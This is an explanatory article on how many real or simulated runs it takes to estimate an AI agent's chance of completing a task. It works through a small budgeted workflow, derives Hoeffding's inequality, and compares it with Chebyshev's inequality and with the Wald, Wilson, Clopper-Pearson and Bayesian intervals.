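# How many simulated runs it takes to estimate an AI agent's chance of completing a task

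## Completion probability and how simulation estimates it

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it use tools, such as a search engine or a command line. The model reads a task, calls tools, and reads the results until it finishes or gives up. People who build or buy agents want to know how often an agent will finish a given task. They cannot learn this from one attempt, because the same agent with the same settings may succeed at a task once and fail the next time. They have to repeat the task, or simulate repeating it, and count the successes.

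A *run*, also called a rollout, is one complete attempt at a task, real or simulated. It scores 1 for success and 0 for failure. A *workflow* is a task split into subtasks, some of which depend on others, with a model or tool carrying out each one. The *completion probability*, p, is the chance that one run succeeds. If the user sets a budget and a deadline, a run must meet both to succeed. *On Time, Within Budget* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition for its workflow planner. Its example is polishing a conference paper within eight hours for at most $100, so a run that produces a well-polished paper after nine hours scores 0.

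The completion probability p is specific to one task, one agent with its settings, and one grading method. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, treat p as fixed but unknown, so the outcome can vary between runs while p stays the same.

### Why identical runs end differently

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, so in theory the same input always produces the same output.

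A model's answers can vary between runs even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports that one model gave 80 different answers when asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave his birthplace as Queens and 8 began "New York City". The answers differed because the server handles several users' requests together, in a batch whose size depends on how busy the server is. Batch size changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a slightly different sum, which can change the model's choice when two tokens are nearly tied. When the researchers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a test job that had taken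 26 seconds took 42.

A small early difference between two runs of an agent can lead to a different plan. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and found that repeated runs usually diverge within the first 1 percent of their length. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model wrote the same 93 tokens before one run searched a single file for a particular piece of code and the other searched the whole directory. The first run ended up patching the wrong place and breaking the program, while the second produced a working fix. Over ten passes through the benchmark, the same agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to 0 did not eliminate the variation.

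Much of the variation comes from sources other than the model's arithmetic. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists ambiguous task wording, tool errors, slow or rate-limited services, and the rules for retries and time-outs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, add that a company hosting a model can change which version the model's name refers to at any time. An agent's results would therefore vary even if its model were perfectly repeatable.

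Results vary between runs more on some tasks than on others. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent attempted each task five times. It passed 24 tasks at least once and 12 of those every time. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software and gives partial credit, reports an expense-claim task on which one model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. A second model scored 0.10 in all three of its runs, which the paper interprets as a sign of a failure that repeats every time. Three runs are weak evidence for that, because an agent that completes a task 30 percent of the time will fail three times in a row about a third of the time.

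### Real runs, simulated users and simulated executions

In a real run, the agent does the task itself with working tools, so the result reflects whatever goes wrong, foreseen or not, and the user pays for the whole run. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that one pass over the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks costs between $715 and $935 for each of three leading models at June 2026 prices, or $1.43 to $1.87 a run. The cost also depends on the program around the model. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate, from list prices, that the same job on the same model cost $0.08 a run through one agent and $1.86 through another. Longer tasks cost far more. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts one attempt at replicating a machine-learning paper at about $400 in model fees alone. It also reports that a public leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730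 runs, with one attempt per task, and that eight attempts per task would cost about $320,000.

Some tasks require the agent to talk to people, as in customer service. Hiring people to play the customers is slow. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) allowed participants 35 to 40 minutes for four conversations. Many tests therefore use a second language model as the customer. The tester still pays for the agent's tokens, but can repeat the conversation at any hour and as often as the budget allows. The resulting success rate is specific to that simulated customer, and the rate with real people can be lower. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured success rates of 63.6 percent with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulators on the same tasks.

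A fully simulated execution doesn't run the agent. A computer instead picks each subtask's outcome at random, using the success rate recorded in past runs. Wang and colleagues stored 512 real runs for every pairing of a model with a subtask, including the result, the time taken and the length of the output. They used a cluster of 512 graphics processors to collect these runs. The simulations then needed only ordinary processors, and each additional one took almost no computation. Such simulations show what the recorded rates imply for the whole workflow, including under budgets and deadlines that nobody has tried, but they cannot reveal a failure that the records do not contain.

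### A workflow small enough to solve exactly

Suppose a workflow has three subtasks in sequence. Each attempt at the first has a 0.9 chance of success, each attempt at the second 0.8, and each attempt at the third 0.7. Every attempt costs $1. The agent retries a failed subtask until it succeeds or the money runs out. There is no deadline, and the attempts are independent.

With $3, every attempt has to succeed, so the completion probability is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504.

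With $4, the agent can afford one failure. A run with exactly one failure contains the same three successes, with chance 0.504, and one failed attempt at the first, second or third subtask, with chance 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. These cases can't overlap, so their chances add up to 0.504 × (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3) = 0.3024. Adding the 0.504 chance of no failures gives a 0.8064 chance of completing the task.

With $5, the agent can fail twice and still complete the task. Both failures may be on the same subtask, with chances 0.1², 0.2² and 0.3², or on two different ones, with chances 0.1 × 0.2, 0.1 × 0.3 and 0.2 × 0.3. These six numbers sum to 0.25, which adds 0.504 × 0.25 = 0.126 to the completion probability and raises it to 0.9324.

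| Budget | Failures the agent can afford | Chance of finishing with exactly that many | Completion probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 0 | 0.504 | 0.504 |
| $4 | 1 | 0.3024 | 0.8064 |
| $5 | 2 | 0.126 | 0.9324 |

### Simulating the workflow

The mathematician Stanisław Ulam had the idea of estimating such chances by repetition in 1946, while playing solitaire during an illness. He wanted the chance that a game would come out, found the combinatorics too hard, and saw that he could lay out a hundred games and count the wins. The method took the name Monte Carlo, after the casino. Applied to the workflow with a $5 budget, it goes like this:

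1. Start at the first subtask with $5.
2. If no money is left, record a 0 and end this execution.
3. Pay $1 and draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below the current subtask's success chance, the attempt succeeds and the next subtask becomes current. Otherwise the current subtask stays where it is.
4. If the third subtask has just succeeded, record a 1 and end this execution. Otherwise go back to step 2.
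5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 until there are N records, then divide the number of 1s by N.

Suppose the random numbers are 0.35, 0.91, 0.42, 0.77 and 0.18. The first subtask succeeds (0.35 is below 0.9). The second fails (0.91 is above 0.8), then succeeds (0.42). The third fails (0.77 is above 0.7), then succeeds (0.18) on the last dollar, so the run is recorded as a 1. With a budget of $4, the same draws would have produced a 0.

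A task with three subtasks doesn't need simulation. Even for a chain of a hundred, a short calculation gives the exact completion probability if prices are fixed, because a program only has to track the current subtask and the money left. Exact calculation becomes harder when subtasks can run side by side, because the program must then track which ones are done. Thirty subtasks that do not depend on one another allow 2³⁰ combinations, about a billion. For each combination, the program must also track the money and time remaining, and because real attempts vary in length and price, few of the resulting situations are the same.

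Searching for the best way to spend the money multiplies the number of cases to consider. In one setting that Wang and colleagues study, the planner picks one of four models for each subtask and launches 1, 4, 16 or 64 attempts at once, which gives 16 options per subtask. Five subtasks that are ready together allow 16⁵ allocations, more than a million, and each allocation can end in 32 patterns of success and failure.

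Each simulated execution follows a single path through the workflow. A bigger workflow makes each execution longer, but it does not by itself raise the number of executions needed for a given accuracy. That number depends on how much the average of the outcomes varies, where each outcome is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it doesn't.

### The observed success rate and its standard error

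Write X₁, X₂, …, X_N for the scores of N runs. The *observed success rate*, p̂ (read "p-hat"), is their average:

p̂ = (X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N) / N

Each score is 1 with chance p and 0 with chance 1 − p, so its expected value is 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p. The average of N scores therefore also has expected value p. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased, meaning that its overshoots and undershoots cancel over many batches of runs. An unbiased estimate can still be far from p. A single run gives an unbiased estimate, but for the $5 workflow that estimate is either 0 or 1, while the true value is 0.9324.

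What N changes is the spread. The variance of one score is the expected value of its square minus the square of its expected value. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, the square of a score is the score itself, and the variance is p − p² = p(1 − p). For independent runs, variances add, so the sum of N scores has variance Np(1 − p). Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N², which leaves p(1 − p)/N. The square root of this is the *standard error*, the typical distance between p̂ and p:

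standard error = √( p(1 − p) / N )

For the $5 budget and N = 100, the standard error is √(0.9324 × 0.0676 / 100), or about 0.025, so an estimate from 100 runs will typically differ from the true 93.24 percent by two or three percentage points. For the $3 budget with the same N, the standard error is 0.050, because p is close to one half, where the outcome is least predictable.

The error shrinks with the square root of N, so halving it takes four times as many runs. Reducing it from 0.025 to 0.0025 takes 10,000 runs. A laptop can simulate this workflow that many times in moments, while 10,000 real runs of a coding agent at $1.43 each would cost $14,300 for a single task.

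The formula assumes that runs are independent. Simulated runs are independent by construction, given a sound random number generator. Real runs need some care to keep them independent, and Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka gave each one a fresh container so that nothing carried over between runs. If a hundred runs all take place during an hour of poor service from the model's host, they tend to fail together, and the true spread is wider than the formula gives.

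### Choosing an accuracy and an error chance

Before deciding on N, a user has to choose two numbers. The *accuracy*, ε (epsilon), is the largest acceptable distance between p̂ and p. The *error chance*, δ (delta), is the accepted chance that the estimate misses by more than that. Confidence is 1 − δ. Together they set a requirement:

Pr( |p̂ − p| > ε ) ≤ δ

Someone who picks ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05 wants an estimate within five percentage points of the true probability, with 95 percent confidence. The two values can be chosen separately. A user comparing rough designs may accept a large ε, while one about to commit a large sum may want both ε and δ to be small.

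Because p is known to be 0.9324 in the $5 workflow, it can be used to check whether 100 executions are enough. The estimate p̂ falls within 0.05 of p when between 89 and 98 executions succeed. Under the binomial distribution, the probability of this is about 95.5 percent. So if the 100 simulations were repeated many times, the interval p̂ plus or minus 0.05 would contain the true value in about 95.5 percent of repetitions. This frequency is the procedure's *coverage*.

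Coverage describes how the procedure performs over many uses, not the probability that any one interval contains the true completion probability, p. Suppose 87 of 100 executions succeed, and the resulting interval, 0.82 to 0.92, misses p. The user could not tell this from the data. To calculate the probability that p lies in a particular interval, the user would have to add an assumption about which values of p were plausible beforehand. A confidence level of 95 percent also does not mean that 95 percent of runs will succeed. When the runs are simulated, p is the completion probability of the simulated workflow, as Wang and colleagues note of their own estimates.

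Calculating the 95.5 percent figure required knowing p, which the runs are meant to estimate. A user who does not know p needs a number of runs that is large enough for any value of p.

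## Hoeffding's inequality and the number of runs it requires

A *concentration inequality* is an upper limit on the chance that an average of random outcomes lies far from its true mean. Hoeffding's inequality is the one that papers on agents commonly use. For N independent runs, each scored 0 or 1 and each with the same completion probability p, it is

Pr( |p̂ − p| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²)

where e is about 2.718. The right-hand side contains the number of runs and the accuracy but not p, so a tester can calculate it before the first run. It holds whether the agent completes the task 2 percent of the time or 98 percent.

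*Some inequalities relating to the partial sum of binomial probabilities* (Okamoto, 1959) proved the one-sided version for counts of successes. In 1963, Wassily Hoeffding published a more general result, which covers averages of independent quantities that stay within fixed limits, even if each has a different distribution. According to *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004), nobody improved on Hoeffding's results until 1995. Engineers who verify systems by simulation still call the version for success rates the Okamoto bound. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) surveyed these engineers' tools and found that three of the eight that estimated a probability from a fixed number of runs used this bound by default.

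Recent agent papers use the inequality in the same form. Wang and colleagues apply it to simulated executions of their whole planner to bound the error in its predicted completion probability. *3SPO* (2026), which presents a method for training language-model agents, applies it to the success rate of each action the agent has tried.

### Deriving the inequality

The derivation begins with overestimates, where p̂ is at least p + ε. It uses Markov's inequality, which holds for any quantity Y that is never negative and any positive number a:

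Pr( Y ≥ a ) ≤ E[Y] / a

E[Y] is the expected value of Y. For example, no more than a tenth of households can earn at least ten times the average income, because otherwise those households alone would earn more than all households combined.

Applied directly to p̂, Markov's inequality gives a limit of p/(p + ε), which does not shrink as runs are added. With p = 0.5 and ε = 0.05 it is 0.91 for any N. Applying it to an exponential works much better. Write S for the number of successes. An overestimate of at least ε means that S − Np is at least Nε. For any positive number s, this is the same event as e^(s(S − Np)) being at least e^(sNε), so Markov's inequality gives

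Pr( p̂ − p ≥ ε ) ≤ e^(−sNε) × E[ e^(s(S − Np)) ]

The exponential turns the sum of N scores into a product of N factors, one per run. Because the runs are independent, the expected value of the product is the product of the expected values:

E[ e^(s(S − Np)) ] = ( E[ e^(s(X − p)) ] )^N

where X is the score of a single run.

The next step is Hoeffding's lemma, which limits each factor:

E[ e^(s(X − p)) ] ≤ e^(s²/8)

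For a score of 0 or 1, the proof is short. The score is 1 with chance p and 0 with chance 1 − p, so the left-hand side equals pe^(s(1 − p)) + (1 − p)e^(−sp). Its natural logarithm is

L(s) = ln(1 − p + pe^s) − sp

At s = 0, both L and its slope are zero. The second derivative of L is q(1 − q), where q = pe^s / (1 − p + pe^s) is between 0 and 1, so the second derivative never exceeds 1/4. Together, these facts imply that L is at most s²/8. This bound does not depend on p because the lemma uses 1/4 for every agent, which is the variance of a fair coin flip, the least predictable case.

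Putting the lemma into the earlier inequality gives

Pr( p̂ − p ≥ ε ) ≤ e^(−sNε + Ns²/8)

This is true for every positive s, so the best choice is the s that minimizes the exponent. Setting the exponent's derivative with respect to s to zero gives −Nε + Ns/4 = 0, so s = 4ε. The exponent is then −4Nε² + 2Nε² = −2Nε².

The chance that p̂ is too low by at least ε is also at most e^(−2Nε²), because underestimating the success rate means overestimating the failure rate by the same amount, and the argument above applies to failures as well as successes. The *union bound* states that the chance of at least one of several errors occurring is at most the sum of their separate chances. The chance that p̂ is off by at least ε in either direction is therefore at most 2e^(−2Nε²).

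Hoeffding's bound is cautious because it assumes the worst-case variance. In the $5 workflow, where p is 0.9324, an estimate from 100 runs misses by more than 0.05 about 4.5 percent of the time. For the same N and ε, the bound is 2e^(−0.5), or 1.21, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1. Budde and colleagues advise against using the bound to estimate probabilities, because exact binomial intervals give the same guarantee with fewer runs. The bound's advantage is that its formula is simple enough to work out by hand.

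### The number of runs

To find the number of runs, set the limit equal to the error chance δ and solve for N:

N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the numerator is ln 40, or 3.689, and the denominator is 0.005. The result is 737.8, which rounds up to 738 runs.

| Accuracy ε | Runs for δ = 0.05 | Runs for δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 185 | 265 |
| 0.05 | 738 | 1,060 |
| 0.02 | 4,612 | 6,623 |
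| 0.01 | 18,445 | 26,492 |

*From Samples to Probabilities*, part of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, works out three of these values (185, 265 and 18,445). It also points out that an absolute guarantee would take infinitely many runs. An agent that fails half the time could succeed 738 times in a row, although the chance is negligible.

The required number of runs is proportional to 1/ε², so, as with the standard error, halving ε takes four times as many runs, and reducing it from 10 percentage points to 1 takes a hundred times as many. *Probability Estimation with Truncated Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2019) gives an extreme example that matters in engineering, where an acceptable failure rate may be a few in a million. For an accuracy of one in a million and an error chance of 0.001, the formula requires about 3.8 trillion simulations.

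Increasing confidence takes far fewer extra runs than increasing precision, because δ appears inside a logarithm. Cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 makes Hoeffding's limit on the chance of an error a hundred times smaller, but it only raises the numerator from ln 40 (3.69) to ln 4,000 (8.29). At ε = 0.05, the number of runs grows from 738 to 1,659, a factor of about 2.25. Another hundredfold cut in δ would add 921 more.

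This makes it practical to check several things at once. Suppose a tester wants to estimate how often an agent meets each of 20 requirements, with 95 percent confidence that all 20 estimates are within 0.05. By the union bound, it is enough to give each estimate an error chance of 0.05/20, or 0.0025, which takes 1,337 runs. The same runs can serve for all 20 requirements because the union bound does not require the errors to be independent, as Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) note in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*.

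A buyer may want protection only against an agent that is worse than estimated. With only one side to cover, the factor of 2 inside the logarithm drops out, and N = ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) gives 600 runs instead of 738.

### Comparison with Chebyshev's inequality

Chebyshev's inequality is an older way to get a number of runs from the variance alone. It limits the chance that a quantity lies at least ε from its mean to the variance divided by ε², and it comes from applying Markov's inequality to the squared distance instead of an exponential. The variance of p̂ is p(1 − p)/N, which is never more than 1/(4N), so

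Pr( |p̂ − p| ≥ ε ) ≤ 1 / (4Nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives N = 1/(4δε²). With ε and δ both 0.05, that is 2,000 runs, against Hoeffding's 738.

The difference grows quickly with the confidence required, because Chebyshev's N is proportional to 1/δ. At δ = 0.01, Chebyshev's inequality requires 10,000 runs and Hoeffding's requires 1,060. At δ = 0.0005, they require 200,000 and 1,659. Chebyshev's inequality gives the smaller number only when δ is above about 0.23, a level few testers would accept.

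Chebyshev's inequality requires only uncorrelated scores, so that their variances add, while the derivation of Hoeffding's inequality requires full independence to split the expected value into N factors. The weaker assumption helps little in most tests of agents, because whatever makes runs dependent, such as an outage at the model's host, usually makes their scores correlated too.

### What a given number of runs can support

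Often the budget fixes N, and the question is how accurate the estimate will be. Solving the same equation for ε gives

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

| Runs | Accuracy at 95 percent confidence | Accuracy at 99 percent confidence | Upper limit on the chance of missing by 0.10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±0.43 | ±0.51 | none below 1 |
| 64 | ±0.17 | ±0.20 | 0.56 |
| 100 | ±0.14 | ±0.16 | 0.27 |
| 500 | ±0.061 | ±0.073 | 0.00009 |

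Ten runs give only a very rough estimate. If nine succeed, the 95 percent interval extends from 0.47 to 1, so the agent might complete the task nearly always or slightly less than half the time.

Wang and colleagues by default run 64 simulations to score each option their planner considers, which gives a guarantee of only ±0.17 for each score. Running more simulations would give a firmer prediction for the whole workflow. The recorded success rates behind the simulations are harder to improve because they come from real runs. Each rate is based on 512 of them, which gives ±0.06.

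Even 100 real runs can be expensive. *AgentAssay* (2026), which proposes cheaper ways to test agents, estimates that a complex run on a leading model costs $5 to $15. Testing 50 scenarios 100 times each would then cost $25,000 to $75,000 for every release. By Hoeffding's inequality, 100 runs give an accuracy of ±0.14 on each scenario. An accuracy of ±0.05 would require 738 runs per scenario and cost $184,500 to $553,500.

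Time can be just as limiting. *Mid-Harness* (2026) tested a small model on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, and the median run took 10.5 minutes. At that pace, 738 consecutive runs of one task would take more than five days. The paper uses three runs per task and cites cost as the reason for not running more. Three runs give a margin of error of ±0.78, so an agent that succeeds all three times could have a completion probability as low as 0.22. The average over all 89 tasks is much more precise than any single task's result because it pools 267 runs.

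Training also commonly uses small numbers of runs. Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used training method, has a model attempt the same problem several times and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) calculates Hoeffding's limit for groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16. For an accuracy of 0.1, the limit is above 1 in all four cases, so the inequality gives no assurance that the average is accurate, although it may be. For an accuracy of 0.3, a group of 16 brings the limit down to about 0.11.

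Adalat and colleagues tested learned strategies in simulated games with 1,000 runs each, which gives a margin of ±0.043. In one game, the strategy had to reach its goal at least 40 percent of the time. The average estimate over five trained versions was 0.503, with an average interval of 0.460 to 0.546, well above the requirement. In another game, the requirement was 80 percent, and the estimate was 0.817, with an interval of 0.774 to 0.860. Because this interval extends below 0.8, 1,000 runs are too few to establish that the true probability meets the requirement. A single strategy with an estimate of 0.817 would need about 6,400 runs to raise the lower end of its interval to 0.8.

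### The conditions and how tests of agents break them

These guarantees hold only if the runs are independent, p is the same in every run, each outcome lies within fixed limits, and the tester chooses N in advance.

Runs stop being independent when something carries over from one to the next. For example, the program around the model can cache complete responses and reuse them, so that each block of ten consecutive runs ends the same way. A log of 740 scores then holds only 74 independent outcomes, and the accuracy at 95 percent confidence is ±0.16 instead of ±0.05. A programming mistake can also restart a simulation's random number generator from the same seed each time, which produces N copies of one run.

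*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that agents inherently break the independence assumption because each step depends on the steps before it. This is a sound objection to treating the steps of a run as separate observations, but it does not apply when each observation is a whole run. The steps within a run may depend on one another in any way, as long as one run does not influence another. The paper also objects that the same instructions can lead to different plans, but the success probability p can still be the same for every run.

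The completion probability changes if the host updates the model during the test. Suppose p is 0.9 for the first 369 runs and 0.7 for the other 369. Hoeffding's general result still holds, but for the average of the two, so the estimate will probably be close to 0.8. That is wrong for both versions, and the user will be working with the one at 0.7. Comparing the two halves of the runs would reveal a drop this large, but a change of two or three percentage points could easily be mistaken for chance.

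An agent can also change itself, for instance by saving notes that it reads in later runs. Its runs then have different values of p and are not independent. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), which studies agents that revise the program around their own model, applies the inequality to new runs of a fixed candidate version. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measure how agents recover from failures. They take a similar precaution by restarting every run from the same saved state, so that only the recovery action and the model's random choices can vary.

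Scores of 0 and 1 meet the condition of fixed limits automatically, and so does partial credit between 0 and 1. The cost of a run may not, because an agent stuck in a loop can keep spending. For outcomes between a and b, the required number of runs is

N = (b − a)² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

If a program stops every run at $10, estimating the average cost to within $0.50 with 95 percent confidence takes 738 runs. Without a cap, no number of runs guarantees this accuracy, because a rare, enormous bill could dominate the average. Budde and colleagues simulated a system in which a rare, very large outcome accounts for much of the mean, and the textbook 95 percent interval from 500 runs contained the true mean only about 39 percent of the time. Limiting both the number of model calls and the price per call also caps the cost of a run.

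The last condition fails when a tester uses the results to decide when to stop. For example, if an agent has p = 0.5, a tester who stops at the first success has a 50% chance of stopping after one run and reporting a perfect score. Some methods are designed for early stopping, but the formula for N is not. Repeating only the runs that timed out has a similar effect, because it replaces failures with new runs that may succeed. The tester should decide before the first run whether a time-out counts as 0.

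Picking the best-scoring option and reporting its success rate from the same runs is a related mistake. If a tester tries 20 prompts and reports the best one's observed rate, that rate is probably partly due to luck. Adalat and colleagues avoided this by picking the best strategy in a first round of runs and estimating its success rate from a new round.

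## Tighter intervals for counts of successes and failures

Hoeffding's bound requires more runs than most agents need, because it allows for a variance of 1/4 whatever p is. The true variance, p(1 − p), is only 0.0475 at p = 0.95 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99. The $5 workflow, with p = 0.9324, has a variance of 0.063, about a quarter of what the bound allows for. The number of runs needed for a given accuracy is roughly proportional to the variance, so most of the runs in a plan based on the bound would be unnecessary for this workflow.

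The bound is loose even at p = 0.5, because e^(−2Nε²) overstates the chance that the estimate is far from p. Hoeffding's result must hold for any scores between 0 and 1, including partial credit. When every score is exactly 0 or 1, p alone determines the distribution of the number of successes, and a method designed for counts can use that distribution to give a tighter interval.

### The Wald, Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals

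The *Wald interval* is the usual textbook one:

p̂ ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂) / N )

The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores has a nearly normal (bell-shaped) distribution. A normal quantity lies within z standard errors of its mean with chance 1 − δ, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. The true standard error depends on p, which the tester doesn't know, so the formula substitutes p̂. This substitution causes the most error when p is near 0 or 1. When p is near 1, for example, a lucky batch of runs makes the estimate too high and the standard error too small, so the interval is centered too high and is too short.

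Edwin Wilson's interval of 1927 keeps the unknown p in the standard error. It contains every value of p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ z √( p(1 − p) / N )

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the *Wilson interval*:

( p̂ + z²/(2N) ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/N + z²/(4N²) ) ) / ( 1 + z²/N )

Suppose 95 of 100 runs succeed, and the tester wants to check whether p could be 0.89. If p were 0.89, the standard error would be 0.031 and the observed rate would be 1.9 standard errors away, so Wilson's interval includes 0.89. The Wald formula calculates the standard error from the observed rate of 0.95, which gives 0.022. The value 0.89 is then 2.8 standard errors away, so the Wald interval excludes it.

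Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson avoided the normal approximation altogether in 1934. If k of N runs succeed, the lower end of the *Clopper-Pearson interval*, p_L, is the completion probability at which k or more successes would have a chance of exactly δ/2. The upper end, p_U, is the one at which k or fewer successes would have that chance:

Σ (i = k to N) C(N, i) p_Lⁱ (1 − p_L)^(N − i) = δ/2

Σ (i = 0 to k) C(N, i) p_Uⁱ (1 − p_U)^(N − i) = δ/2

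C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the N runs succeed. If every run succeeds, the upper end is 1, and if every run fails, the lower end is 0. Statistical software computes the ends from the beta distribution, a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. The lower end, p_L, is the δ/2 quantile of Beta(k, N − k + 1), and the upper end, p_U, is the 1 − δ/2 quantile of Beta(k + 1, N − k).

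### 95 successes in 100, and 20 in 20

| 95 percent interval | 95 of 100 runs succeed | 20 of 20 runs succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.814 to 1 | 0.696 to 1 |
| Wald | 0.907 to 0.993 | 1 to 1 |
| Wilson | 0.888 to 0.978 | 0.839 to 1 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.887 to 0.984 | 0.832 to 1 |

With 95 successes in 100 runs, the Wald, Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals are roughly half as wide as Hoeffding's, even after Hoeffding's is cut off at 1. A buyer who requires a completion probability of at least 0.9 would accept the agent based on the Wald interval, which lies entirely above 0.9, but not based on the Wilson or Clopper-Pearson interval, which both extend below it. The lower end of the Clopper-Pearson interval is 0.887 because an agent with that completion probability would succeed 95 or more times in only 2.5 percent of 100-run batches.

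When an agent succeeds in 20 of 20 runs, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero, so the Wald interval has zero width at any confidence level. But 20 runs cannot show that an agent never fails. The lower end of the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval solves p²⁰ = 0.025, which gives 0.832, so the interval still includes the success rate of an agent that fails one run in six. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports the same problem in real results. On a 20-question test in which models had to spell out strings of letters with 26 tools, one per letter, some Wald intervals had zero width and others extended outside the range from 0 to 1.

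The collapse can happen often. If a user simulates the $5 workflow 20 times, the chance that all 20 runs succeed is 0.9324²⁰, or about 25 percent. The Wald interval then contains only the value 1 and misses the true p of 0.9324. The true coverage of each method is the total binomial probability of the counts whose intervals contain 0.9324. For nominal 95 percent intervals, the true coverage is 75 percent for Wald, 96 percent for Wilson and 99 percent for Clopper-Pearson.

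### Coverage for every p, or on average

Clopper-Pearson's coverage is at least 1 − δ for every p, and usually higher, like the 99 percent in this example. Counts are whole numbers, so the probability in each tail jumps from one value to the next, and the method always keeps it at or below δ/2.

Budde and colleagues work in statistical model checking, where engineers write a formal model of a system, such as a communication protocol, and run it at random many times to estimate the probability that it reaches a given state. They judge an interval method by whether its coverage is at least the promised level for every p, and call it sound if so. The Okamoto bound (Hoeffding's inequality for success rates) and the Clopper-Pearson interval meet this standard. The Wald and Wilson intervals do not, because their coverage reaches the promised level at best on average over all values of p. Among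 the tools surveyed, three used the Okamoto bound for a fixed number of runs, two used Clopper-Pearson, and three used the normal approximation or a closely related method.

Clopper-Pearson gives a sound interval with far fewer runs than the Okamoto bound. For an accuracy of 0.01 at 95 percent confidence, it requires at most 9,701 runs, while the Okamoto bound requires 18,445 whatever the results. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) proves that the worst case for Clopper-Pearson is an observed rate of one half, so a tester can fix N in advance without knowing p. If the observed rate is near 0 or 1, the same 9,701 runs give a much narrower interval. As with Hoeffding's formula, recomputing the interval after each run and stopping once it is narrow enough breaks the guarantee.

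The Wilson interval's coverage dips at some values of p near 1. With 19 successes in 20 runs, the upper end of the interval is 0.991. If p is slightly above that, the interval contains p only when all 20 runs succeed, which happens about 84 percent of the time. More runs do not remove the dip. With 100 runs, coverage still falls to 84 percent when p is just above 0.998. The continuity correction, a small adjustment for the fact that counts are whole numbers, improves coverage. Meggendorfer and two colleagues listed the corrected Wilson interval among the methods that keep their coverage for every p, but the three later reported, with Budde and Hartmanns, that its coverage falls slightly short at high confidence levels when p is near 0 or 1.

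Bowyer and colleagues tested the intervals differently and reached a different recommendation. They drew 100 values of p evenly from 0 to 1 and, for each value, simulated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 scores). They counted how often each interval contained the p that had produced the data. The 95 percent Wald interval contained it 92.5 percent of the time with 100 scores, and less often with fewer. The bootstrap, which builds an interval by resampling the observed scores, also contained p too rarely. Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the stated level at every size.

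A *Bayesian interval* starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each value of p is before the first run. Bowyer and colleagues treat all values from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After k successes in N runs, p then has the distribution Beta(k + 1, N − k + 1), and the 95 percent interval extends from the 2.5 to the 97.5 percent quantile. For 95 successes in 100 runs, this gives 0.888 to 0.978, the same as Wilson's interval to three decimals. The Bayesian interval always lies inside the Clopper-Pearson interval. If the prior is right, p has a 95 percent probability of lying in the Bayesian interval computed from the observed runs.

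Meggendorfer and colleagues avoid Bayesian intervals because they see no way to justify a prior for an arbitrary system. This objection matters in practice for agents because a developer usually tests an agent after weeks of improving it, so a completion probability of 0.95 is more plausible than one of 0.05. When Bowyer and colleagues tried values of p that did not match their uniform prior, Bayesian coverage generally stayed at least as good as that of the Wald interval, but this is a low standard because the Wald interval performs poorly.

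The Bayesian interval can fail completely when the true completion probability, p, is very close to 1. After 20 successes in 20 runs, it extends from 0.839 to 0.9988. No other count gives a higher upper end, so if p is 0.9995, the interval never contains it. This failure barely affects the average coverage over all p, because values above 0.9988 make up only about a thousandth of the range. A Bayesian interval that puts the whole 5 percent at the low end avoids the problem, because after 20 successes it extends from 0.867 to 1.

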